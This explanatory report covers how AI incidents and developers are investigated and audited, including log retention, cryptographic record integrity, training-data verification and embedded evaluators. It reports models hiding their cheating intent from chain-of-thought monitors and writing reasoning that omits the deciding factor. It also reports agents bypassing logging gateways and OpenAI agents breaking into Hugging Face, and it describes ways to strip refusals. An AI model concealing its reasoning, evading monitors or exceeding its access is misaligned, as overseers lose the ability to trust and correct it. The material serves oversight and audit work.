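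For high-risk systems, the retention rules in Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act apply to the logs that the system automatically generates, without distinguishing core records from full text. On that wording, a deployer that deletes automatically logged transcripts after 30 days would need a basis in another law, such as data protection law. This gives providers an awkward incentive to design systems that log less, since there is then less to keep. The purposes listed in Article 12 set only a vague minimum for what the system must log.

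A company has to stop routine deletion of relevant records when a dispute or official inquiry begins, or when it can reasonably expect one. Lawyers call this a legal hold. In the United States, the duty can arise before anyone has filed a lawsuit, and a court may penalise a party that fails to preserve evidence. Amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026 allow the AI Office to order companies under its supervision to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. A hold should cover the transcripts as well as the old system prompts, filter rules and model versions to which they refer, and the company should immediately ask its suppliers to do the same.

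### Reasoning text as evidence

A transcript may include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. The model produces this text in the same way as its other outputs, and the text may not describe the computation that led to the action. If the office agent wrote "the customer asked for the full history, so I will attach the account notes", the investigator can't assume that this was why it attached them.

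Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The percentages may not hold for newer models, but the experiment shows that a model can write a plausible explanation that omits the deciding factor.

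Training can make a model's chain of thought less revealing. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported that a model penalised for writing down its intention to cheat learned to cheat without writing it down. But *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that hiding is much harder when a task is too difficult to do without written reasoning. The chain of thought is therefore likely to reveal more about a complicated plan than about a quick choice. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that chain of thought was becoming less useful for monitoring its models, so this may be changing.

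An investigator should still keep the reasoning text and read it as a source of leads. A statement in it that matches the later tool calls is good evidence, especially if it includes something the agent could only have learned from a particular document. Finding no suspicious statements proves little. In the email case, the investigator could test the agent's stated reason by running the task 200 times with the customer's request for the full history and 200 times without it. If the agent attaches the account notes equally often in both sets of runs, the stated reason was probably not the cause.

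Several providers keep the model's original chain of thought and show their customers only a summary written by another model. A deployer's log may therefore contain only the summary, which is another reason to send the provider a preservation request early.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The more completely a log records what happened, the more information it contains about people who have nothing to do with the dispute. This conflict between completeness and privacy arose in the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The Times wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to find out how often the chatbot reproduced the newspaper's articles. OpenAI normally deleted a conversation within 30 days of a user's request.

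On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until further notice. The order covered conversations that users had chosen to delete and those that privacy laws might require OpenAI to delete. According to OpenAI, it affected users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and business customers who used its models through their own software and had no special agreement on deletion. It did not affect Enterprise or Edu users. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June.

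The hold lasted more than four months. On 9 October, Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the news publishers had identified.

By then the parties were arguing about how many of the stored conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million, drawn from December 2022 to November 2024. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample was irrelevant. On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and on 2 December she refused to reconsider. Stein upheld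 her decision on 5 January 2026.

The judges relied on three protections: OpenAI would remove identifying details, a court order would restrict who could see the logs, and the sample was tiny compared with the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held. They also accepted that conversations without any copied articles could be relevant, for example to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. That reasoning is statistically sound, because nobody can calculate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles if they have only the conversations in which it did.

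Logs can still identify people after names and addresses are removed, because people describe their own lives in what they type. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries with the usernames replaced by numbers, and New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches. The court's restrictions on access therefore matter more than removing these details, and the risk of identification grows with every conversation the lawyers receive.

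The preservation order is harder to defend than the sample. The publishers needed to know how often something happened, and they might have learned almost as much from a random selection of new conversations, set aside before users could delete them, as from a hold on everything. A sample wouldn't help a family trying to prove what a chatbot told their child on one night, but a hold on a single account would, if they asked for it before the deletion date.

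## Proving that records are complete and unaltered

The party under investigation usually holds most of the evidence, so an investigator needs to know how far to trust its records. Suppose the software company in the pharmacy case produces a statement, dated 30 January, in which an employee confirms that the helpline transcripts were properly licensed. If somebody changed the date last week, the record lacks integrity. If the file leaves out a letter in which the vendor withdrew the licence, the record is incomplete. If the employee never looked at the licence, the statement may have been false when she wrote it.

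Cryptography is very good at detecting alterations, but it helps much less with omissions and hardly at all with false entries. Whether a record is complete depends mainly on where the recording takes place, and checking whether it is true depends mainly on comparing it with independent evidence.

### Fingerprints, chains and trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. SHA-256, which is widely used, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. An auditor who noted the hash of a test report in March can hash the report again in October to see whether it has changed. The auditor can't use the hash to find out what changed or to restore the original.

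The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose links its entries in a hash chain, which protects their order as well as their content. The logging program hashes each new entry together with the previous entry's hash. If someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored with entry 501, and a program that replays the chain reports the mismatch. But a person who controls the whole file can edit entry 500 and recompute every later hash, which takes a laptop seconds even for a million entries. They can also delete the last 50 entries and still leave a valid chain. A successful check therefore shows only that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log", as Ojewale and colleagues put it. To detect a rewritten or shortened chain, someone outside the company has to hold a recent hash.

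A Merkle tree lets an auditor check a single record using little data. A program builds the tree by hashing every record, then joining the hashes in pairs and hashing each pair, round after round, until only one hash, the root, is left. With 1,048,576 records, this takes 20 rounds. To prove that one record belongs to the set, the company supplies the record and the neighbouring hash at each of the 20 levels. At 32 bytes each, these hashes total 640 bytes, while the hashes of all the records would total more than 33 megabytes. The auditor hashes the record, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash and hashes again, and after 20 such steps should get the root.

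The company can thus show an auditor one customer's conversation and keep the others confidential. But the proof shows only that this conversation is in the tree. If the company never added a conversation, the auditor cannot tell from the root that it is missing.

### Signatures and outside witnesses

To sign a record digitally, the signer's software hashes it and uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this record, but if several people share the key, it does not show which of them signed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap for AI agents, where existing protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it.

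The owner of a key can also sign a new document today and put last year's date on it. An outside time-stamping service prevents this. The company sends the service the root of its records, and the service adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together. The service never receives the records themselves. If the company later alters a record, the records will no longer match the stamped root. Since July 2016, the date and time on a stamp from a qualified provider have been legally presumed accurate under the EU's eIDAS Regulation.

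A time stamp shows that a record existed by a certain moment, but not when the event it describes took place. Insiders can still rewrite anything they entered since the last stamp, so a company that sends its root once a day gives them up to a day to do so. A dishonest company could also keep two sets of records, get both stamped and produce whichever suits it. Publishing each root in a public log makes this much harder, because everyone can see that there are two roots.

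### Linking a dataset to a released model

Signed statements can connect the steps of the development pipeline. In the pharmacy case, the data team would sign the root of dataset version 9. The training software would sign a statement that run 47 used the dataset with that root, a specific code version and a specific starting model, and produced a model file with a specific hash. The testers and the head of product would sign their results and approval for the same hash, and the server would check the hash when loading the model. An auditor can then check that the hashes match from each step to the next. Nobody could quietly replace the contents of a folder called "latest", because the root would change.

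In model signing, the developer signs a list of the model's files and their hashes, and the user checks the files against this list before loading them. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in April 2025. The check detects files that someone swapped or damaged after signing, but not faults planted in the model before signing.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets and software libraries in a product, with their versions, suppliers and licences. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software inventories, have fields for models and datasets. If a dataset turns out to contain dangerous advice, a company with such inventories can quickly find the products that depend on it. But the supplier writes the inventory, and although a customer can scan the product for undeclared libraries, no scan of a finished model will reliably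 list its training data.

The signed statement about run 47 has the same weakness. The training software could sign that it used dataset version 9 while reading from another folder, and all the hashes would still match.

### Stronger proofs and their cost

Researchers have tried to close this gap by checking the training itself. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that the developer give a verifier the data, code and checkpoints to check for contradictions. Their main test relies on a model doing temporarily better on text it has just been trained on than on comparable new text. If the developer claims to have used certain documents between checkpoints 8 and 9, the model's advantage on them should jump at checkpoint 9. The developer must also derive the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one document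 would change the order of all the data. This makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that fits a finished model.

In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the tests exposed invented checkpoints. They also showed when the developer had skipped documents it claimed to have used. Undeclared extra data is harder to find, because the verifier doesn't have the documents to test. Re-running part of the training can reveal it, but this is expensive. If the developer had hidden a modest amount of data in one of 18 segments and the verifier re-ran two at random, the verifier would miss it eight times out of nine. Choi and colleagues accept that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden triggers for harmful behaviour). It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own training material during training.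 This is a large gap, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists another research task that matters to copyright holders, which is to prove that a model was *not* trained on a given work.

The verifier in this scheme sees all the developer's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by letting someone prove the result of a calculation without revealing the data that went into it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system that works in two stages. The developer first publishes hashes of its training data and final parameters, with a proof that training on this data produced these parameters. An auditor then sends a question as a program, for example one that looks for training images resembling a photographer's work. The developer runs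 the program on the same hidden data and returns the answer with a second proof.

The first proof covers every training step from a random or public starting point, so no undeclared data can have been used. Of these methods, it comes closest to proving completeness, though only for one training run. The protocol reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against poisoned data.

Results from 2026 extend such proofs to language models, but for narrower claims. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that prove steps of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. At the reported speeds, proving 1,000 steps one after another would take between one and a half and three days. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats proving the full training of a large language model as impractical and proves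 a test score instead. The developer commits to a model by publishing a kind of fingerprint of its parameters, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The developer therefore can't tune the model to those texts or substitute a better-behaved model, but the auditor learns nothing about how the developer trained it.

Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, then sign a statement (an attestation) that identifies the program by its hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to run safety tests when the developer and auditor do not trust each other. Each loads its material encrypted. The hardware then signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the statement goes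 into a public log. Customers can later check that the model they are using is the one that got this score.

| Method | Tested on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | Language models of up to 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of the original training compute, plus any segments the verifier re-runs |
| ZKAudit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | Small image classifiers and film recommenders | Up to 328 seconds to prove one training step on one image; $108 for a copyright audit of 1,020 images |
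| Proof of fine-tuning steps (review by Xia and colleagues) | Models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | Two to four minutes a step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |
| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | Separate operations on synthetic data, at the dimensions of models of up to 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the largest, added up from the separate operations |
| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor |

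The high overhead of Attestable Audits came mostly from running the model on general-purpose processors. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured sealed operation on recent AI chips and found that well-configured models lost 1 to 3 per cent of their speed when answering requests. Training on eight chips slowed by 10 to 13 per cent. Both work for Confidential.ai, and they tested a single server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had described sealed operation across several graphics processors as still unsupported, so the technology has since advanced. But the largest training runs use thousands of chips in many servers, and nobody has yet shown comparable figures for those. For older chips, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) reduces the overhead by having a small sealed program recompute random samples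 of the work that unprotected processors have done.

Attestation is already in commercial use. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure cloud offers a service with a publicly verifiable policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, its runtime software and its system prompt.

Relying on an attestation means trusting the chip's manufacturer and the chip's built-in protection. Asad and Grunseid measured only the overhead of that protection and did not test whether it holds. In October 2025, academics published TEE.fail, an attack that attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted keys that could be used to forge Intel attestations. Such an attack requires physical access, which an outside hacker seldom has but a developer with its own data centre always does. For a serious dispute,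 the hardware should therefore be somewhere the developer does not control.

### What reaches the record

All these methods would preserve a false statement about the licence just as well as a true one. A zero-knowledge proof that no training image resembles a photographer's work is only as reliable as the program that measures resemblance. An auditor has to ask the vendor for the licence to find out whether it exists.

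A record is complete only if every action passes through a recording point that the recorded system cannot write to. If the office agent keeps its own log, it can leave out an email, either through a fault or because an attacker has given it hidden instructions to do so. The company should instead put a gateway between the agent and the mail server. Only the gateway has the mail server's password. It writes a numbered entry for each request before passing it on, and the agent cannot edit or delete these entries. If the gateway cannot write an entry, for instance because its disk is full, it should refuse to send the email.

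The arrangement fails if an agent can bypass the gateway. An agent that can run commands on its computer may be able to reach an outside mail service directly, so the network has to block every connection except the one to the gateway. Agents can find routes that nobody planned for, as OpenAI's did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Training records have the same weakness, because an engineer with unrestricted access to the chips can start a run without using the recording software.

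### Custody and cross-checks

The people whose work the records describe should not be able to delete them. A company can send a copy of each entry to storage run by other administrators or, better, by an outside firm. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a ledger run by a neutral party when several organisations contribute records. The storage should be write-once, with a retention period that no single administrator can shorten. Early deletion should require two people's approval and be recorded.

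Privacy law may still require the company to erase what a customer typed. The company can store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain, so that erasing the text leaves the chain intact. The software should add a long random number to each text before hashing it, and erase the number along with the text. Otherwise someone could guess a short message, such as a name, and confirm the guess by hashing it.

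Auditors can look for missing entries by comparing the developer's records with records kept by others. For example, if a mail provider counted 412 messages and the gateway's log lists 409, then three emails took another route or someone removed their entries. Auditors can check training records against the cloud provider's bill. If the bill shows 61,000 chip-hours in February and the recorded runs account for 52,000, the developer has to explain the other 9,000. They may have gone to idle machines, crashed runs or an undeclared model.

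A comparison of this kind reveals only large gaps. A fine-tuning run of 100 chip-hours would make up less than 0.2 per cent of that bill, yet could be enough to remove a model's safety training. Network records can help detect small runs, because copying a large model out of storage leaves a visible transfer. If a developer owns its data centre, there is no cloud bill, so the auditor would have to use chip counters or electricity readings and check who controls the meters.

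## Setting an audit's scope, level of assurance and access

An auditor can compare a developer's training records with its cloud bill only if the developer agrees to hand over both. The two sides usually settle such terms in a contract before the audit starts, and even a skilled auditor can learn little if the terms are bad.

### Deciding what to audit

An audit should answer a question that someone actually has. In the pharmacy case, the chain might ask whether it can keep offering the chat assistant to the public, its insurer might ask how many claims to expect, and a regulator might ask whether the provider broke the law. These questions require different evidence, so the contract should name the party whose decision the audit will inform.

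The auditor then turns the question into claims that evidence could disprove, such as that the assistant gives a wrong dose in fewer than one in 1,000 answers about children's medicines. "The assistant is safe" is too vague to test. The wording also affects how much testing is needed. To be 95 per cent confident in the claim about doses, an auditor needs about 3,000 independent answers with no wrong doses. For developers of frontier models, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

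An auditor needs a criterion for judging each claim. Legal duties carry the most weight, but they are often general, and some of the EU's don't apply yet. A published standard may cover something other than the claim. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a certificate doesn't show that a particular product gives correct answers. The company's own policy is the easiest to check but may demand very little. If the provider's policy required only a 400-question test before release, version 3.2 of the assistant met it, even though none of the questions concerned children. An auditor should use the company's policy to check whether the company keeps its promises, and an outside criterion to judge whether those promises are good enough. Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria for frontier models with enough detail, and they want auditors to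 be free to choose their own measures.

The contract must also identify the exact system, including the model version, standing instructions, filters, tools and permitted users. The pharmacists and the public used the same version of the assistant, but the risks were different. The contract should also state the period the audit covers. Auditors of cloud services offer one report on whether a client's controls were well designed on a given day, and another on whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A company that fixed its controls a week before the audit could pass the one-day examination and fail the longer one.

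Finally, the two sides should agree which changes will void the audit's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance when one of them no longer holds. For the pharmacy assistant, a new model version, a looser dose filter or a new group of users should void the conclusion, but a cosmetic change such as a new logo should not. Nobody has agreed how large a change in a model's capabilities should trigger a new audit. Brundage and colleagues propose examining an organisation's governance once or twice a year, reviewing the system after each release or serious incident, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically and continuously.

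An auditor may find halfway through that the helpline transcripts were also used for another product. The contract should allow the auditor to follow such leads, because a company can otherwise use a narrow scope to keep a promise in form but not in substance. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference. Financial auditors usually respond more mildly, by qualifying their opinion or declining to give one. In either case, the auditor should report what they asked for and did not get.

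### How a correct finding can mislead

An audit can be accurate about what it examined and still leave readers with a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

*Portfolio blindness* occurs when an auditor examines a developer's most visible system and misses a riskier one. A developer may have dozens of models, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Someone auditing ChatGPT in July 2026 could have reached a correct and favourable conclusion without examining the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that month.

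*Configuration drift* makes a finding out of date. Suppose an auditor confirms that the pharmacy assistant's filter stops nearly every wrong dose. A week later, pharmacists complain that it blocks too many correct answers, and an engineer loosens it. The audit report is still on the chain's website, but more wrong doses now get through. A check that the deployed model matches the audited one would not reveal the change, so the auditor has to check the filter settings as well.

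Safe components can also make an unsafe whole, which the paper calls *non-compositional safety*. For example, a model may reliably refuse to write a fraudulent invoice but, in three separate sessions, find out who supplies a company, write a polite payment reminder and design a letterhead in the supplier's style. A fraudster can combine these into a fraudulent invoice. Judging a system by its components can also overstate the risk, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

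A *boundary mismatch* occurs when an auditor tests a well-defended route into a system but the valuable assets can be reached by a weaker one. For example, testers might attack a developer's public interface for a month without success, while hundreds of employees can copy files from its research servers. In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing the company's AI trade secrets, which he had uploaded to a personal account.

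Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit should mainly assess the company as a whole, examining its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. But in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel warns that results can vary for more reasons as testing moves from a model to a system to several interacting agents. Auditors therefore still need narrow, repeatable tests, but they should choose what to test from a full list of the company's models, deployments and internal tools. If the audit report lists what they left out and why, readers can see how far the findings extend.

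### Levels of assurance

Financial auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. An accountant who reviews a company's half-year figures gives limited assurance. She questions managers, compares the figures with earlier ones and, if all seems well, reports that nothing has come to her attention to suggest a material error. An auditor of annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. He also confirms balances with banks, counts stock and traces a sample of sales to invoices, and then states positively that the accounts give a true and fair view. If the company had invented a customer, the accountant would probably miss it as long as sales grew at a plausible rate, while the auditor might discover it by writing to the customer.

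Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

**AAL-1** provides limited assurance. The auditor examines one system, mostly by sending it requests. The developer provides several versions of the model, lets the auditor switch safety filters on and off, and shares some internal documents. The auditor interviews a few key employees but trusts nearly everything the company states about its training and practices. At this level, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but not an undisclosed system or a gap between the documents and what staff do. Like the accountant, the auditor concludes only that they found no evidence of a problem. The paper acknowledges that some other fields would not count this as an audit.

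At **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)**, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The work includes repeating a sample of the company's tests, testing the model without its safeguards, reading release decisions and samples of training logs, interviewing staff in several departments, and confirming that the model in service is the one being audited. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked test results. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so a hidden training run could go undetected. In this respect AAL-2 provides less assurance than an ordinary financial audit, which must be designed to find material misstatements from fraud as well as error.

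At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, several auditors work with the company for years. They have the full parameters and training data, follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and may examine any system or decision. They assume that the monitoring equipment works, that nobody has tampered with the hardware supply, and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

**AAL-4, very high assurance.** The auditors assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Independent teams make unannounced inspections, use hardware that attests to what it is running, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Even then, the auditors have to trust well-studied cryptography and accept that somebody might invent an entirely new method of evasion. This level follows the model of arms-control treaty verification, and the paper suggests that a US-China agreement on AI safety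 might require this level of assurance.

| Level | Length of the work | Rough cost | When the paper expected it to be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
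| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They call AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible, though in their summary they describe both as not yet feasible. The dates for these two levels look optimistic, because nobody has yet shown sealed operation at the scale of the largest training runs. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

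### What each form of access reveals

Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help anyone attack a power station's control system. An auditor who can only send the model requests (black-box access) tries 1,000 of them, and the model refuses every time. This test could easily miss a rare failure that would soon occur in a product with millions of users.

With grey-box access, which is partial access to the model's internals, the auditor can also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities may show a small chance that the model will start its answer with "Certainly". The auditor can then look for prompt wordings that raise that chance, instead of waiting for a rare answer to turn up.

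With full access to a model's parameters, called white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to a request would most weaken the model's refusal. The auditor can also look for patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany deception, though researchers can interpret only part of that activity.

An auditor who can fine-tune the model might train it on a hundred examples of obedient answers. If the model then gives a workable plan of attack, it already had the knowledge and its refusal was easy to remove. A thief who stole the model's parameters could remove it the same way. If the fine-tuned model still fails, the auditor has better evidence that it lacks the ability, although a more skilled trainer might succeed.

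None of these tests shows whether the developer knew about the weakness. To find that out, the auditor needs documents, conversations with staff and sometimes a site visit. An engineer may mention a worrying test that nobody wrote up, or a model missing from the official list. The best form of access therefore depends on the claim being audited. For example, an auditor checking whether managers followed the release procedure would learn almost nothing from the model's parameters.

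Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. They also need access to its internals and what the paper called outside-the-box access, meaning information about the data, code, documentation and internal tests. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025. In 2026, developers began to give a few outside organisations much deeper access.

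### How developers admit outsiders now

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the developers' earlier position and describes practice among the members of this industry body. It leaves the developer to decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they should look. Outsiders may confirm the developer's own tests, apply different methods or supply missing expertise. Confirmation can mean repeating a test whose result fell just short of a danger threshold, but the forum warns that exact repetition may be impossible where it would reveal trade secrets. Leaving these decisions to the developer is a sensible way to organise help with testing, but it is a weak basis for an audit because the company being audited sets the scope.

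METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, obtained broader terms for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them internally. The companies had no right to approve the final report, according to Secure AI Now's commentary *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, which recommends the exercise as a template for legislation. Access to internal models matters most, because an audit of public products would miss them.

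In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions and speak directly to staff. It also acknowledged that no standards existed for what they should see or how they should report it.

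Anthropic set out its first detailed terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within narrowly defined categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing the redacted text.

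Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The middle tier gives them more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access, but most evaluators get less. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the programme is meant to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

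OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named the research organisations METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with staff, according to OpenAI's list as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish its findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

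Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI gives auditors detailed access within a limited scope. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and read the model's reasoning and rewards from training runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But the agreement covers only specified claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, though not merely because it is unfavourable.

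In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before they have any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

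Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The published terms support that conclusion. An employee with doubts about a model is unlikely to raise them if the first step is to notify the employer. The programme could still produce good answers to the questions in its scope, but it is a set of focused studies and not yet an audit of the company. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to AAL-3 because it is broad and ongoing, but some areas are off limits to METR, and AAL-3 requires that the auditor be able to examine everything.

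### Protecting secrets without weakening the audit

Developers have reason to be careful about giving auditors access. A thief can steal a model's parameters from an auditor who holds a copy, and an evaluator who learns how a company trains its models might take that knowledge to a rival.

Companies that plan to merge have a similar problem, because each must examine the other's secrets before knowing whether the deal will go through. They use clean rooms, which are isolated offices or computer systems, and clean teams, whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where they could exploit it. Brundage and colleagues propose such arrangements for AI audits, along with monitored company laptops, non-disclosure agreements and liability for leaks. They also propose giving access on a need-to-know basis, so that one auditor might see the model's parameters and another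 the records of management decisions.

These safeguards largely address the concern about theft. An auditor who works on the developer's machines does not need a copy of the parameters, and giving six more people access under the same controls as existing staff adds little risk. Sealed hardware could reduce the risk further, but Brundage and colleagues report that a trial involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

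A secure room must also protect the auditor's tests from the developer. If the company sees the questions, it can train the model to answer them, and the next audit will measure little more than memory. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that one measure under discussion in October was to have developers' own employees observe the embedded teams at work. This is hard to accept, because an observer could learn the tests and discourage colleagues from speaking freely. Automatic records of which files the evaluators open, without the content of their tests or interviews, would address much of the concern behind this measure while interfering less with the audit.

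It is harder to stop evaluators from carrying what they learn at one developer to another. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Another measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would further limit the few people who can do the work. Anthropic and METR chose instead to restrict access to the embedded team's material. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. That seems proportionate, although it also prevents METR from using one company's confidential practices to judge another's.

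Fear of leaks to other developers is also why Anthropic withholds its models' architecture, according to Clubic. The company says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the need is great enough. But architecture can directly affect risk. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the reasoning text would become less useful, and evaluators who did not know about the design might not think to ask about it.

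A secure room does not solve the problem when the evidence of risk is a trade secret. In November 2026, METR published a report on how fast Anthropic was developing its models, under an arrangement separate from the embedded programme. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too. The second reason, a safety argument, has some force, but an outsider cannot tell from the published text which redactions it justifies and which only protect Anthropic's business.

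Publication rights therefore matter as much as access. Reuters reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, weeks after both had publicly endorsed evaluators' independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that established evaluators controlled their conclusions and what they published. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. It also agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

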